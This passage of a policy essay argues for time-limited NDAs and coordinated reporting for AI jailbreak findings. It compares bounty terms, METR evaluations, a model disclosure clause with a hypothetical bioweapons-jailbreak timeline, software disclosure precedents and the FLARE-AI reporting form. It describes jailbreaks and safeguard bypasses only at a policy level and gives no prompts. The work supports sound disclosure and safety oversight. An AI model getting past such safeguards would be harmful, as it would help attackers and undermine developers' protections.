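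Most of these reasons lapse when the product comes out, and OpenAI's contracts partly reflect this. In one excerpt that OpenAI published, the outputs of "Non-Public Models" are confidential, but a model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. A tester could therefore wait for the launch, but would still need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The definition also includes individual snapshots of a model, so results from an early version that was never released to the public could remain confidential permanently.

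In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which remain protected for as long as they are trade secrets. The excerpt also exempts non-commercial research based on a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Two years is a long time in this field, where the bio bounty dropped GPT-5.5 about three months after opening a round for it. Still, OpenAI has agreed to an end date in at least one kind of testing contract, which makes it harder to argue that such contracts cannot work with one.

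Trade secrets may need longer protection, but testers can often remove them without losing the result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, submitted its report on GPT-5 to OpenAI for review before publication. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the material cut from the report: details of assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

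### Repairs on the developer's own servers

Publishing a software vulnerability prompts users to install a patch. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, because the developer changes the filters on its own servers, often within ten days in Anthropic's experience, and every customer gets the new version at once. Publication therefore loses much of the benefit it has in software. Neither company has given this as a reason for its NDAs, but it would be a good one. If a public report cannot help customers protect themselves, even a small risk that it helps an attacker may seem too great.

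This argument does not apply to models that people run on their own computers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Anyone can download them, and OpenAI cannot change the copies afterwards. Even for hosted models, a central fix may not reach every version equally. Anthropic's safety rules require the company to document how its models stay protected when they run in a partner's environment, where the safeguards may differ. Anthropic keeps that documentation confidential, though a business that buys Claude through such a partner might well want to read it.

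Even when a repair reaches everyone, customers and governments have other reasons to want the information. A company building a product on a model needs to know how often the model's safeguards fail and how quickly the developer restores them. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models to be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. An outsider would struggle to check this forecast without knowing when each jailbreak appeared and when it stopped working.

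Governments already act on information about jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5 in response to an alleged jailbreak that was limited to cyber tasks. After access returned, Anthropic wrote that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. A government that seldom sees jailbreak reports will struggle to judge whether the next one is serious enough to justify a shutdown.

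### What developers tell their testers

Developers may tell testers more if the testers cannot pass it on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that the exchange of safety information quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The forum was writing about exchanges between developers, researchers, governments and civil society, but the same fears could make a developer guarded with a tester it has hired or invited.

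At least one tester, METR, finds confidentiality useful. In November 2025 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard NDA. To forecast OpenAI's progress, METR had to guess how long the company might have been using similar models internally before the release. It assumed 60 days, then received confidential information that let it answer the question with more certainty. OpenAI also gave METR assurances about the model's training, including that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR considers it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and thinks it reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

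But METR also disclosed that this arrangement gave OpenAI the legal power to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI did not do so, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, because OpenAI had that power, METR warned the public against treating the evaluation as robust oversight.

A few months later, METR tried to keep the confidential details while removing the veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Each company decided which of its own non-public facts could appear, but none had the right to approve the report. METR reports that it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial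 independence than in earlier outside evaluations, which suggests that developers' openness did not depend on a veto.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve working relationships, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The pilot therefore shows that four large developers will give access to a tester whose conclusions they cannot veto, but not that a tester can publish freely without losing any access. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

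The law may also make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2028 an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits and endorsed the bill, argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Under this model, the auditor can see confidential material and the public gets a summary.

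Candour is a weaker argument for confidentiality in OpenAI's bio bounty, since the model is already on sale. OpenAI may have good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could do so without making every finding confidential.

### Records that could end up in court

Fear of lawsuits may also explain some of the secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A plaintiff claiming negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a dated report of a jailbreak followed by months of inaction would be strong evidence of that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered, and that bounties then put the remaining finders under an NDA.

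Developers have some reason to fear disclosure. Safety staff need to write frankly about problems, and some of what they write will later look worse than it was. If every severity rating could be used against the company in court, lawyers would advise staff to write less, and the company might be slower to notice real dangers.

It is uncertain how far concern about liability explains the NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public backlash. That shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability shaped its bounty terms. Anthropic lobbied against the same bill from the start, yet the confidentiality clause in its CBRN bounty covers even resolved jailbreaks.

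A company's wish to avoid creating evidence against itself does not give the public a reason to accept secrecy. The same evidence would help a careful developer by showing that it investigated a report and fixed the flaw promptly. An NDA also does not reliably keep evidence out of court. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published lets testers disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings. The NDA is more likely to keep injured people from learning that they have grounds to sue. If the worry is that companies will be punished for honest reporting, lawmakers could protect those that share safety information, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, without requiring testers to stay silent.

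## The case for confidentiality that expires

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for red teamers, but with limits. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, while the tester's duty to stay silent about everything else would expire after a fix or a set period. The NDA would also let the tester notify government institutions and report a jailbreak to any other developer whose model it defeats.

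This is in one respect more cautious than Project Zero's practice of publishing the technical details once its deadline passes, because an AI tester would keep the prompt secret even then. That addresses most of the worry about variants of a fixed jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this approach with testers' current choice between keeping their findings secret indefinitely and posting them on X, as many jailbreakers do.

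### A model clause

The proposal is an outline and does not specify how long the confidentiality period should last, whether the prompts can ever be published, or who decides whether a fix works. The clause below fills those gaps with illustrative terms, some borrowed from existing disclosure policies.

1. The tester keeps the finding confidential until every affected developer has confirmed a fix, or until 90 days after the first report, whichever comes first. If a developer is close to a fix as day 90 approaches, the referee may extend the period once, by 14 days.
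2. The tester may then publish which models the jailbreak affected, what kind of harm it allowed, how severe it was, and the dates of the report and of each fix.
3. Full prompts, harmful outputs and any detail that would let a reader reconstruct them stay secret after that date. The referee may later release a prompt that no longer poses a danger, but never a harmful output.
4. From the first day, the tester may send the prompt to any other developer whose model it defeats. The tester may also tell a designated government body that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how severe it is, but may not send the prompt.
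5. The referee is an outside expert whom both parties choose before testing starts. Within ten days of a complaint, the referee decides whether a fix works or whether a draft reveals too much. A dispute about a fix does not extend the period in term 1.

Ninety days is generous for a hosted model, since the developer does not have to wait for users to install anything. A limit of 30 or 45 days, like those Anthropic will set for other vendors from January 2027, would be easy to justify, but the longer limit gives the developer time to build a new kind of defence. The 14-day extension comes from Anthropic's policy for bugs it finds in other people's software.

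Term 1 delays publication until every developer has a fix, because an account published after the first fix would draw attention to models that were still exposed. This lets the slowest developer hold up publication, so the clause also needs a final date.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert, with a role like the referee's, hear appeals against a developer's severity grading. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off and its published statistics included the decision. The model clause gives the referee power over timing and doesn't let the developer overrule the referee's decisions, because a developer that could do so could bring back permanent secrecy.

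Even some critics of NDAs would oppose the exception for governments. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards on disclosure, objects to a Chinese law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because they make companies tell the authorities about unpatched vulnerabilities. The EU's reporting duties took effect in September 2026. In The Record's *The nature of bug bounty programs is changing*, an interview published while the EU act was still a proposal, she argues that each additional party told makes a leak more likely and that governments want vulnerabilities for their own attacks. Leaving out the technical details does not reassure her, because attackers start searching once they know which component is vulnerable.

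Term 4 is milder than the rules Moussouris opposes, since it permits a report without requiring one. It could also limit reports to agencies that promise to use them only for defence. US civilian agencies already follow such a rule for vulnerabilities that outsiders report in the agencies' own systems. According to HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a summary of a 2020 order, they may not pass those reports to the process in which the government decides whether to keep a vulnerability secret for its own use. The exception would still let more people know about an unfixed jailbreak, which is a good reason to leave the prompt out of the report.

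### One jailbreak under two contracts

Suppose a tester in Developer A's bounty finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, and the same prompt works on models from Developers B and C. The table compares what happens to the finding under the model clause and under a permanent NDA with no exceptions. The public terms of the paid bounties read like the second.

| Day | Model clause | Permanent NDA |
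|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester sends the prompt to A, B and C, and tells a government body that all three models have a severe flaw | The tester sends the prompt to A alone |
| 3 | A and B acknowledge the report, but C does not reply | A acknowledges the report |
| 12 | A announces a fix, and the tester finds that it works | A announces a fix, while B's and C's models remain exposed |
| 25 | B announces a fix | B and C have heard nothing from the tester |
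| 31 | The tester finds that a reworded prompt still works on B's model, B disagrees, and the referee takes the case | No change |
| 41 | The referee agrees with the tester | No change |
| 58 | B's second fix works | No change |
| 90 | C has still not replied, and the tester publishes a high-level account | The tester stays silent |
| 365 | The prompt and the harmful outputs are still secret | The tester is still silent, and B's and C's models may still be exposed |

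In the account published on day 90, the tester would report that A needed 12 days and B 58, and that C had not confirmed a fix. If C had confirmed one on day 70, the tester could have published then. If C had asked for more time and shown progress, the tester could have waited until day 104 to publish.

Neither contract gives the public the prompt or the model's answers, but they differ in who can act on the finding. Under the clause, B and C can start work on the first day. Under the permanent NDA, they depend on A to pass the finding on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and the tester may never learn whether A did. The government body would also depend on A. Under the clause, C's customers learn on day 90 that the model may still give this kind of help, and can restrict how their own staff and users reach it. Under the permanent NDA, they would have to find out from C or from an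 attack.

The contracts differ most if A wrongly rejects the report. Under the clause, the tester can take a dispute about the fix to the referee, and B, C and the government body already know about the jailbreak. Under the permanent NDA, A is the only company that knows about it.

The clause also has drawbacks. Two more companies hold a working jailbreak, and the copy sent to C may be sitting in an inbox that nobody reads. Attackers as well as customers can read the account published on day 90 and learn from it that C's model is worth trying. The clause permits publication but doesn't require it, so the tester could leave C out, but that would remove most of the pressure on C to respond.

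Testers also want proof of what they found and when, which they can have without revealing the finding. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) does this for software bugs that the company's models discover. For each finding, it lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the bug, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A red teamer could write a high-level description of a jailbreak and post its hash on day 0, then publish the description on day 90 with the dates of any fixes, so that anyone could check that the description had not changed.

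### Permanent silence in software bounties

Some software companies already use confidentiality agreements that never expire, and lawyers and security researchers have criticised them for it. In an August 2025 talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, the technology lawyer Albert warned that companies sometimes direct reports to a commercial bounty platform and accept them only under an agreement that can bar researchers from ever sharing their findings. Albert argued that this undermines the bargain behind coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder's silence is temporary, and called on companies and platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure.

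As Albert also discussed, courts do not enforce every promise of silence. In the United States, they can refuse to enforce a contract that violates public policy. But a researcher would usually have to breach the agreement to find out whether a court would enforce it. Much of the pressure to comply also doesn't depend on a court. A company can withhold the bounty, a platform can close the researcher's account, and either can withdraw its legal safe harbour. If the contract set an expiry date for confidentiality, a tester could speak after that date without relying on a judge's view of public policy.

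Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), endorsed Albert's talk and repeated his 2007 point that waiting for the vendor works only as long as the finder can threaten to publish everything. A permanent NDA removes that threat, so the vendor has less reason to hurry.

When the trade publication CSO investigated bug bounty platforms in April 2020, Bugcrowd told it that 90 per cent of its programmes were private, which CSO took to mean that researchers had to sign an NDA. Some platforms barred researchers from even mentioning that a private programme existed. PayPal referred all bug reporters to its private programme on HackerOne, and offered a safe harbour only to those who accepted terms that forbade publication without its written approval. So PayPal's NDA also applied to people who had come across a problem by chance and wanted no payment.

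Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, told CSO that the platforms were "perverting the entire ecosystem". She argued that compulsory non-disclosure breaks the process set out in ISO 29147, the international standard on disclosure, because the standard exists to get advice out to affected users as well as to bring reports in. The text of the standard supports her, since it lists transparency and accountability among the reasons for publishing advisories. She pointed out that she stood to profit if HackerOne went public, but her consultancy advises companies on bounties, so she was not a disinterested critic.

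HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice defended private programmes. He told CSO that opening a channel to the public is technically simple but politically hard, because companies have legal and regulatory concerns to settle first. A private bounty, he said, lets them build a relationship with a few researchers before they accept reports from everyone. Rice conceded that this approach was open to debate and claimed only that it suited some organisations. He also maintained that HackerOne's separate disclosure product lets a company follow the standard in full.

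Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it*, suggests that researchers join private programmes mainly because there is less competition, which makes it easier to be the first to find a bug and collect the reward. But Palant also argues that private bounties are really penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its systems. A stranger who happens to find a vulnerability probably doesn't know the programme exists, so it cannot encourage them to report what they found.

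Rice's defence works better for a company new to outside testing than for OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which have run security bounties for years. Rice is also defending the use of a small invited group, which a company can do under an NDA that expires. If Palant is right that private bounties are penetration tests, some secrecy is normal during the work, but the company still needs another channel for everyone else.

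The US government rejected permanent silence for its own systems. CISA's draft of the 2020 directive let civilian agencies ask only for "a reasonably time-limited restriction" on outside disclosure, Security Magazine reported. The limit was meant to make agencies investigate and resolve reports promptly, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The final version forbids agencies from trying to restrict a reporter's ability to tell others, according to HackerOne's summary. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* asks researchers to allow "a reasonable amount of time" for a fix before they publish. These rules apply to unpaid reports of ordinary vulnerabilities, not to CBRN jailbreaks. Still, some of the agencies have very sensitive systems, and CISA decided that they could manage without a permanent veto over disclosure.

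### The Zoom case

The software engineer Jonathan Leitschuh turned down a bounty to remain free to publish. On 26 March 2019, Leitschuh reported to Zoom, the video-calling company, that any website could join a Mac user to a call with the camera on, and set a 90-day deadline. *Assessing a Zoom Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Houshmand, 2020), a teaching exercise, reproduces Leitschuh's timeline of what followed.

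Zoom offered a bounty on day 1, and Leitschuh declined it because the terms would have barred publication even after a patch. Zoom confirmed the vulnerability on day 10. The two sides first met to discuss the planned patch on day 77, when Leitschuh pointed out ways around it. Zoom reported a fix on day 87. On day 90 Leitschuh found that Zoom had only implemented a quick fix he had suggested in his first email, but he still did not publish. On day 103 the camera problem came back because of an error in the fix. Zoom corrected the error the next day, but Leitschuh found another way around the fix and published everything.

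Zoom had rated the problem as low risk because users could choose their own camera settings, and it called the NDA standard practice, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission*. Zoom's Mac app also left behind a hidden web server that could reinstall the app after a user deleted it. Zoom announced a patch for the server the day after publication, following criticism.

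One day of publicity produced the patch that more than three months of private discussion had not. The case is good evidence that the freedom to publish can make a slow vendor act, although a single case cannot show how often it does. Publishing also carried a risk, because Leitschuh released a working method while some users were still exposed, though Zoom said it knew of no abuse. Under the model clause, a tester in Leitschuh's position could have announced the problem and how Zoom had handled it, but would have had to withhold the method.

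Leitschuh did not object to being paid, and he advised other researchers to take Zoom bugs to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays for vulnerabilities, gives vendors 120 days to fix them and lets the finder publish. The programme shows that a buyer can pay for a report without requiring the finder to keep it secret permanently.

### What finders do when a channel fails

The best survey evidence on finders' behaviour is ten years old. A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, presented the results in November 2016. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* covers 414 security researchers, just over half of them in the United States. Among all respondents, 92 per cent generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, 4 per cent usually went straight to the public and 4 per cent usually told nobody.

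Still, more than a quarter of them had published a vulnerability because a vendor missed a deadline, and another 20 per cent had considered it. Poor communication was a common complaint. Seventy per cent expected the vendor to keep in touch while it investigated their report, but only 15 per cent expected money in return. Nearly all expected the vendor to tell them when it had resolved the problem, but only 58 per cent had received such a notice.

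The working group recruited its respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that they were probably more familiar with disclosure than most. The true share of finders who coordinate may therefore be lower than 92 per cent. The survey also predates AI red teaming, and someone with a bioweapons jailbreak may be more reluctant to publish than someone with a browser bug. But the survey suggests that finders who publish without the vendor's agreement have often tried to cooperate first.

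More than nine in ten of the researchers surveyed wanted some deadline for a fix, but only 18 per cent of those thought vendors should meet it whatever the circumstances. The 14-day extension in the model clause fits that preference better than a rigid date would.

A dispute in 2026 followed a similar course, if the researcher's account is right. In May a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a series of unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with code that exploited them. The researcher claimed to have reported them to Microsoft first, and alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account used to report bugs. Microsoft replied that the researcher had published without coordinating properly. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, treats the case as a breakdown of trust for which Microsoft bears much of the blame. Whoever was at fault, Windows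 users had less protection than a 90-day embargo would have given.

Some people may decline to test at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a technology forum, mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bio bounty. Several objected that participants could do nothing if OpenAI rejected a submission, and one wrote that the subject suited their interests but an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many skilled testers stay away, but in software, well-known researchers have done so. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero said publicly in 2019 that he refuses to agree to any terms before reporting a vulnerability, CSO noted.

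### The rules OpenAI applies to others

A developer that insists on the right to publish other companies' bugs cannot easily deny the same right to people who test its own models. The comparison is strongest for OpenAI, whose *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* shows that it will not let a vendor keep a finding secret indefinitely. The policy sets no deadline, though, so it is not evidence that OpenAI would accept a fixed one.

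OpenAI lists six circumstances in which it may publish, only one of which depends on the vendor's permission. The others include credible evidence that attackers are using the bug, a vendor that seems unlikely to act, and a need to protect the public interest. OpenAI says it may also publish if there is "a material difference in views around severity or patching". Testers in its bio bounty are likely to have that kind of disagreement with OpenAI, but the bounty's public terms give them no right to publish when they do.

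The differences between OpenAI's bug reports and a tester's findings justify some limits on testers, but not a permanent ban on publishing the dates of a report and a fix. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it takes more care than a lone tester, because one of its security engineers has to review each report before it goes out and a second engineer checks any bug that a colleague found by hand. That supports a check on what testers publish, which the referee would provide. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that a bug in someone's software is less dangerous than a bioweapons jailbreak. That supports keeping the prompt secret, which the clause already does.

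Anthropic uses disclosure deadlines, but they can slip. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and volunteers maintain much of this software. The security company VulnCheck noted in June that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so this was not necessarily a breach. Anthropic sometimes chooses to wait even though no NDA prevents it from publishing, so allowing testers to publish after a set date would not make all of them do so.

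Anthropic has also loosened confidentiality agreements after signing them. Organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use its Claude Mythos models to find software vulnerabilities, initially asked for the agreements. In May 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Anthropic said it had adapted them as the programme matured so that partners could share important information widely. The agreements concerned software bugs, not jailbreaks, but they show that Anthropic can revise such terms during a programme.

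### Agreeing on what counts as fixed

A sceptic could object that a disclosure deadline makes sense only if both sides can tell when the problem is fixed, and for a jailbreak they may not be able to. Anthropic has acknowledged that developers and governments don't share a way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Defining what counts as a successful fix is at least as hard.

The objection does not apply to the final date, because the 90-day limit, like Project Zero's current deadline, expires whether or not anyone agrees about the fix. In the Zoom case, CSO wrote that Zoom had failed to ship a patch within 90 days, Zoom said it had fixed the problem on day 87, and Leitschuh considered the fix inadequate. Leitschuh could publish without settling the dispute. Under an otherwise permanent NDA that ended only when the developer declared a jailbreak resolved, a researcher would have to wait for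 that declaration.

The definition of a fix matters more for publication before day 90, which the model clause allows only if every developer confirms a fix. A narrow definition requires only that the reported prompt no longer succeed. A developer can meet that standard in a day while slightly different prompts still work. A broad definition requires that no variant succeed, which a developer might never be able to prove. If the clause had no final date, the broad definition would make a temporary NDA permanent.

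The contract could set a test between the two, agreed before testing begins. The referee would try the reported prompt and a fixed number of machine-written variants, and the fix would count as working if fewer than an agreed share succeeded. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but neither side could move it once a report had arrived. The clause also gives developers a reason to be honest about their progress. A developer that declares a fix too early risks having the referee reject it. If it instead withholds confirmation to delay publication, the account published on day 90 will list the flaw as unfixed.

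The harder case is a dangerous jailbreak that every party agrees is still unfixed on day 90. The public account would leave out the prompt, but Moussouris's warning that attackers start searching once they know where to look would still fully apply. For CBRN jailbreaks, the parties could let the referee postpone the account for longer than 14 days, provided that the government body and the other affected developers already had their reports. That would weaken the pressure on the developer, but the developer could no longer decide alone to wait.

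## The case for shared reporting and a neutral coordinator

An NDA that expires helps only people who have signed one, and most people who come across a flaw in an AI model have no contract with its developer. Many of these flaws are not jailbreaks. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) give the examples of bad mental health advice and intimate images made without the subject's consent. They write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. With 32 co-authors, they called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected.

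A flaw can transfer from one company's model to another's, and it can reappear in dozens of products built on the same model. Lauren McIlvenny leads an AI incident response team at the Software Engineering Institute. She says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report a problem in one system don't check whether other vendors' systems have it too. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

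The research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention found universal jailbreaks in only two of four models, which suggests that the same techniques do not work equally well on every model. So somebody has to try each jailbreak on each model to learn whether it transfers, and a lone tester may not have access to all the models.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Everyone expects an AI model to make some mistakes, so it is hard to decide which ones deserve a report. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. But an easy way to get past the filter is a real problem. Some other errors are so bad that a developer would consider even one unacceptable.

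Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Their scheme, coordinated flaw disclosure, starts with an extended model card, in which the developer sets out the model's intended uses, boundaries and known limitations. A reporter then has to show that the model's behaviour departs from the card.

The scope can widen to include common uses that the developer did not foresee. Suppose a card describes a model as a tool for summarising documents, but thousands of people ask it for medical advice. Dangerous medical advice could then become reportable. The scheme also includes automated checks that help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel that rules on disputes and borderline cases.

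Cattell and colleagues illustrate the need for a panel with Facebook's content moderation. A critic could collect moderation errors that look damning but reflect only the expected error rate. The company could also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. Without a neutral judge, the public would be misled in either case. The panel would have a harder job than the referee in the model NDA clause, who only has to decide whether a jailbreak still works and whether a draft reveals too much. It would also have to consider questions about bias, where the report itself may rest on a biased sample.

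The developer's control of the model card is a weak point in this design. A vague or narrow card would leave outsiders little to report, and the scope would widen only after someone showed that a new use was common. Evidence also disappears quickly, because users often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are using and cannot reproduce a flaw once the developer has changed the model.

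Organisers tried the scheme in 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. Hundreds of red teamers received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FLARE-AI* that the event showed structured outside testing is feasible at scale. Ghosh co-wrote both papers, so this conclusion is partly the designers' assessment of their own work. A conference event also provides little evidence of how a permanent scheme would work if a developer disliked the panel's rulings.

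### The British proposal

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published a proposal limited to "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far methods from software security could help. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies started from the NCSC's existing guidance on vulnerability disclosure and drew on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming contest. They suggested principles for both bounty and disclosure programmes.

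Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main practices for a disclosure programme. A developer should define the scope so that participants know what counts as success. Before launch, it should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds, so that outsiders don't spend time reporting problems it could have found. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

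The agencies welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched, but warned that reports could take considerable effort to sort and manage, and that a developer without mature security practices might mishandle them. They also cautioned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

The proposal leaves several questions to further research, including what incentives participants need, how to mitigate the weaknesses they find, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. It does not settle how public a programme should be, so it takes no clear position on NDAs. It also leaves open how companies could jointly handle an attack that transfers between models. A developer could follow all of its principles and still learn nothing about jailbreaks reported to its competitors.

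### What the existing forms offer

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is meant to reach all the affected organisations with one form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Researchers had repeatedly asked its designers where to report flaws that affected several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

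Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and organisations that collect AI incidents. Three allow anonymous reports, nine provide some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The table shows seven of the 12 alongside FLARE-AI. MITRE ATLAS is a non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database gathers incidents reported in the news.

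| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
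| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes | No |

The count of nine makes publication look easier than it is. It includes the security channels of OpenAI and Anthropic, which exclude most jailbreaks and set no date after which a finder may publish without the company's agreement. The survey may also be out of date, because the Anthropic form that Longpre and colleagues looked at in July 2025 appears to belong to the unpaid programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026. If so, one of the three anonymous routes no longer exists.

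Longer forms do not always collect the right details. Developers told the designers that they need to know the exact version of a model and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms record only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or will soon do so, although recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

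Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail, so the designers settled on six required fields, with up to 30 for those willing to fill them in. Most of the organisations were North American or European. The trials identified confusing questions but did not measure whether people would report more flaws.

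### The path of one report

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets models from three developers to help with a cyberattack. The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers yes only to the second, and the site then shows just the questions relevant to a vulnerability.

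FLARE-AI requires an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The researcher can also add contact details, evidence, steps for reproducing the flaw and any plans to publish. The site turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

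The site shows the researcher a list of possible recipients, with some already selected based on the researcher's answers. In this case, those are the three developers, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and perhaps an incident database. The researcher decides who receives the report. In the full design, developers get all the technical details, while incident databases get only information suitable for the public. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

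FLARE-AI does not set an embargo or publish anything. The researcher and the recipients still have to agree on when a fix is due and what the researcher may say afterwards. A researcher bound by an NDA from one of the paid bounties would also gain little, because filing fewer forms would not change what the NDA forbids.

Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when someone does it to document a flaw. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI blocks reports involving such material at the opening questions and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

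Child-safety experts recommended that people send the evidence to the authorities and file a separate report without it, perhaps limited to fixed fields that name the model and flag the risk. Blocking the submission entirely is legally safer, but the developer then has to learn about the flaw some other way.

### The link to VINCE

A report sent to CERT/CC enters the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the platform the centre uses to manage software cases. Staff from CERT/CC and McIlvenny's team review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on the model. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also assign a CVE number and publish a note telling users about the flaw.

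CERT/CC is the most valuable connection in the design because it has decades of experience and is willing to publish without a vendor's consent. But its tools were made for software. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When researchers bypassed Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw received no CVE number. A serious jailbreak might qualify for a similar note. Biased or misleading answers seem much less likely to, so FLARE-AI accepts a wider range of flaws than CERT/CC is equipped to handle.

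Much of the system was still a demonstration at launch. Zhu and colleagues wrote that when users chose recipients, the site produced a list and a downloadable report, but that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They were still working with developers and coordinators to complete the delivery system. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the project was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage.

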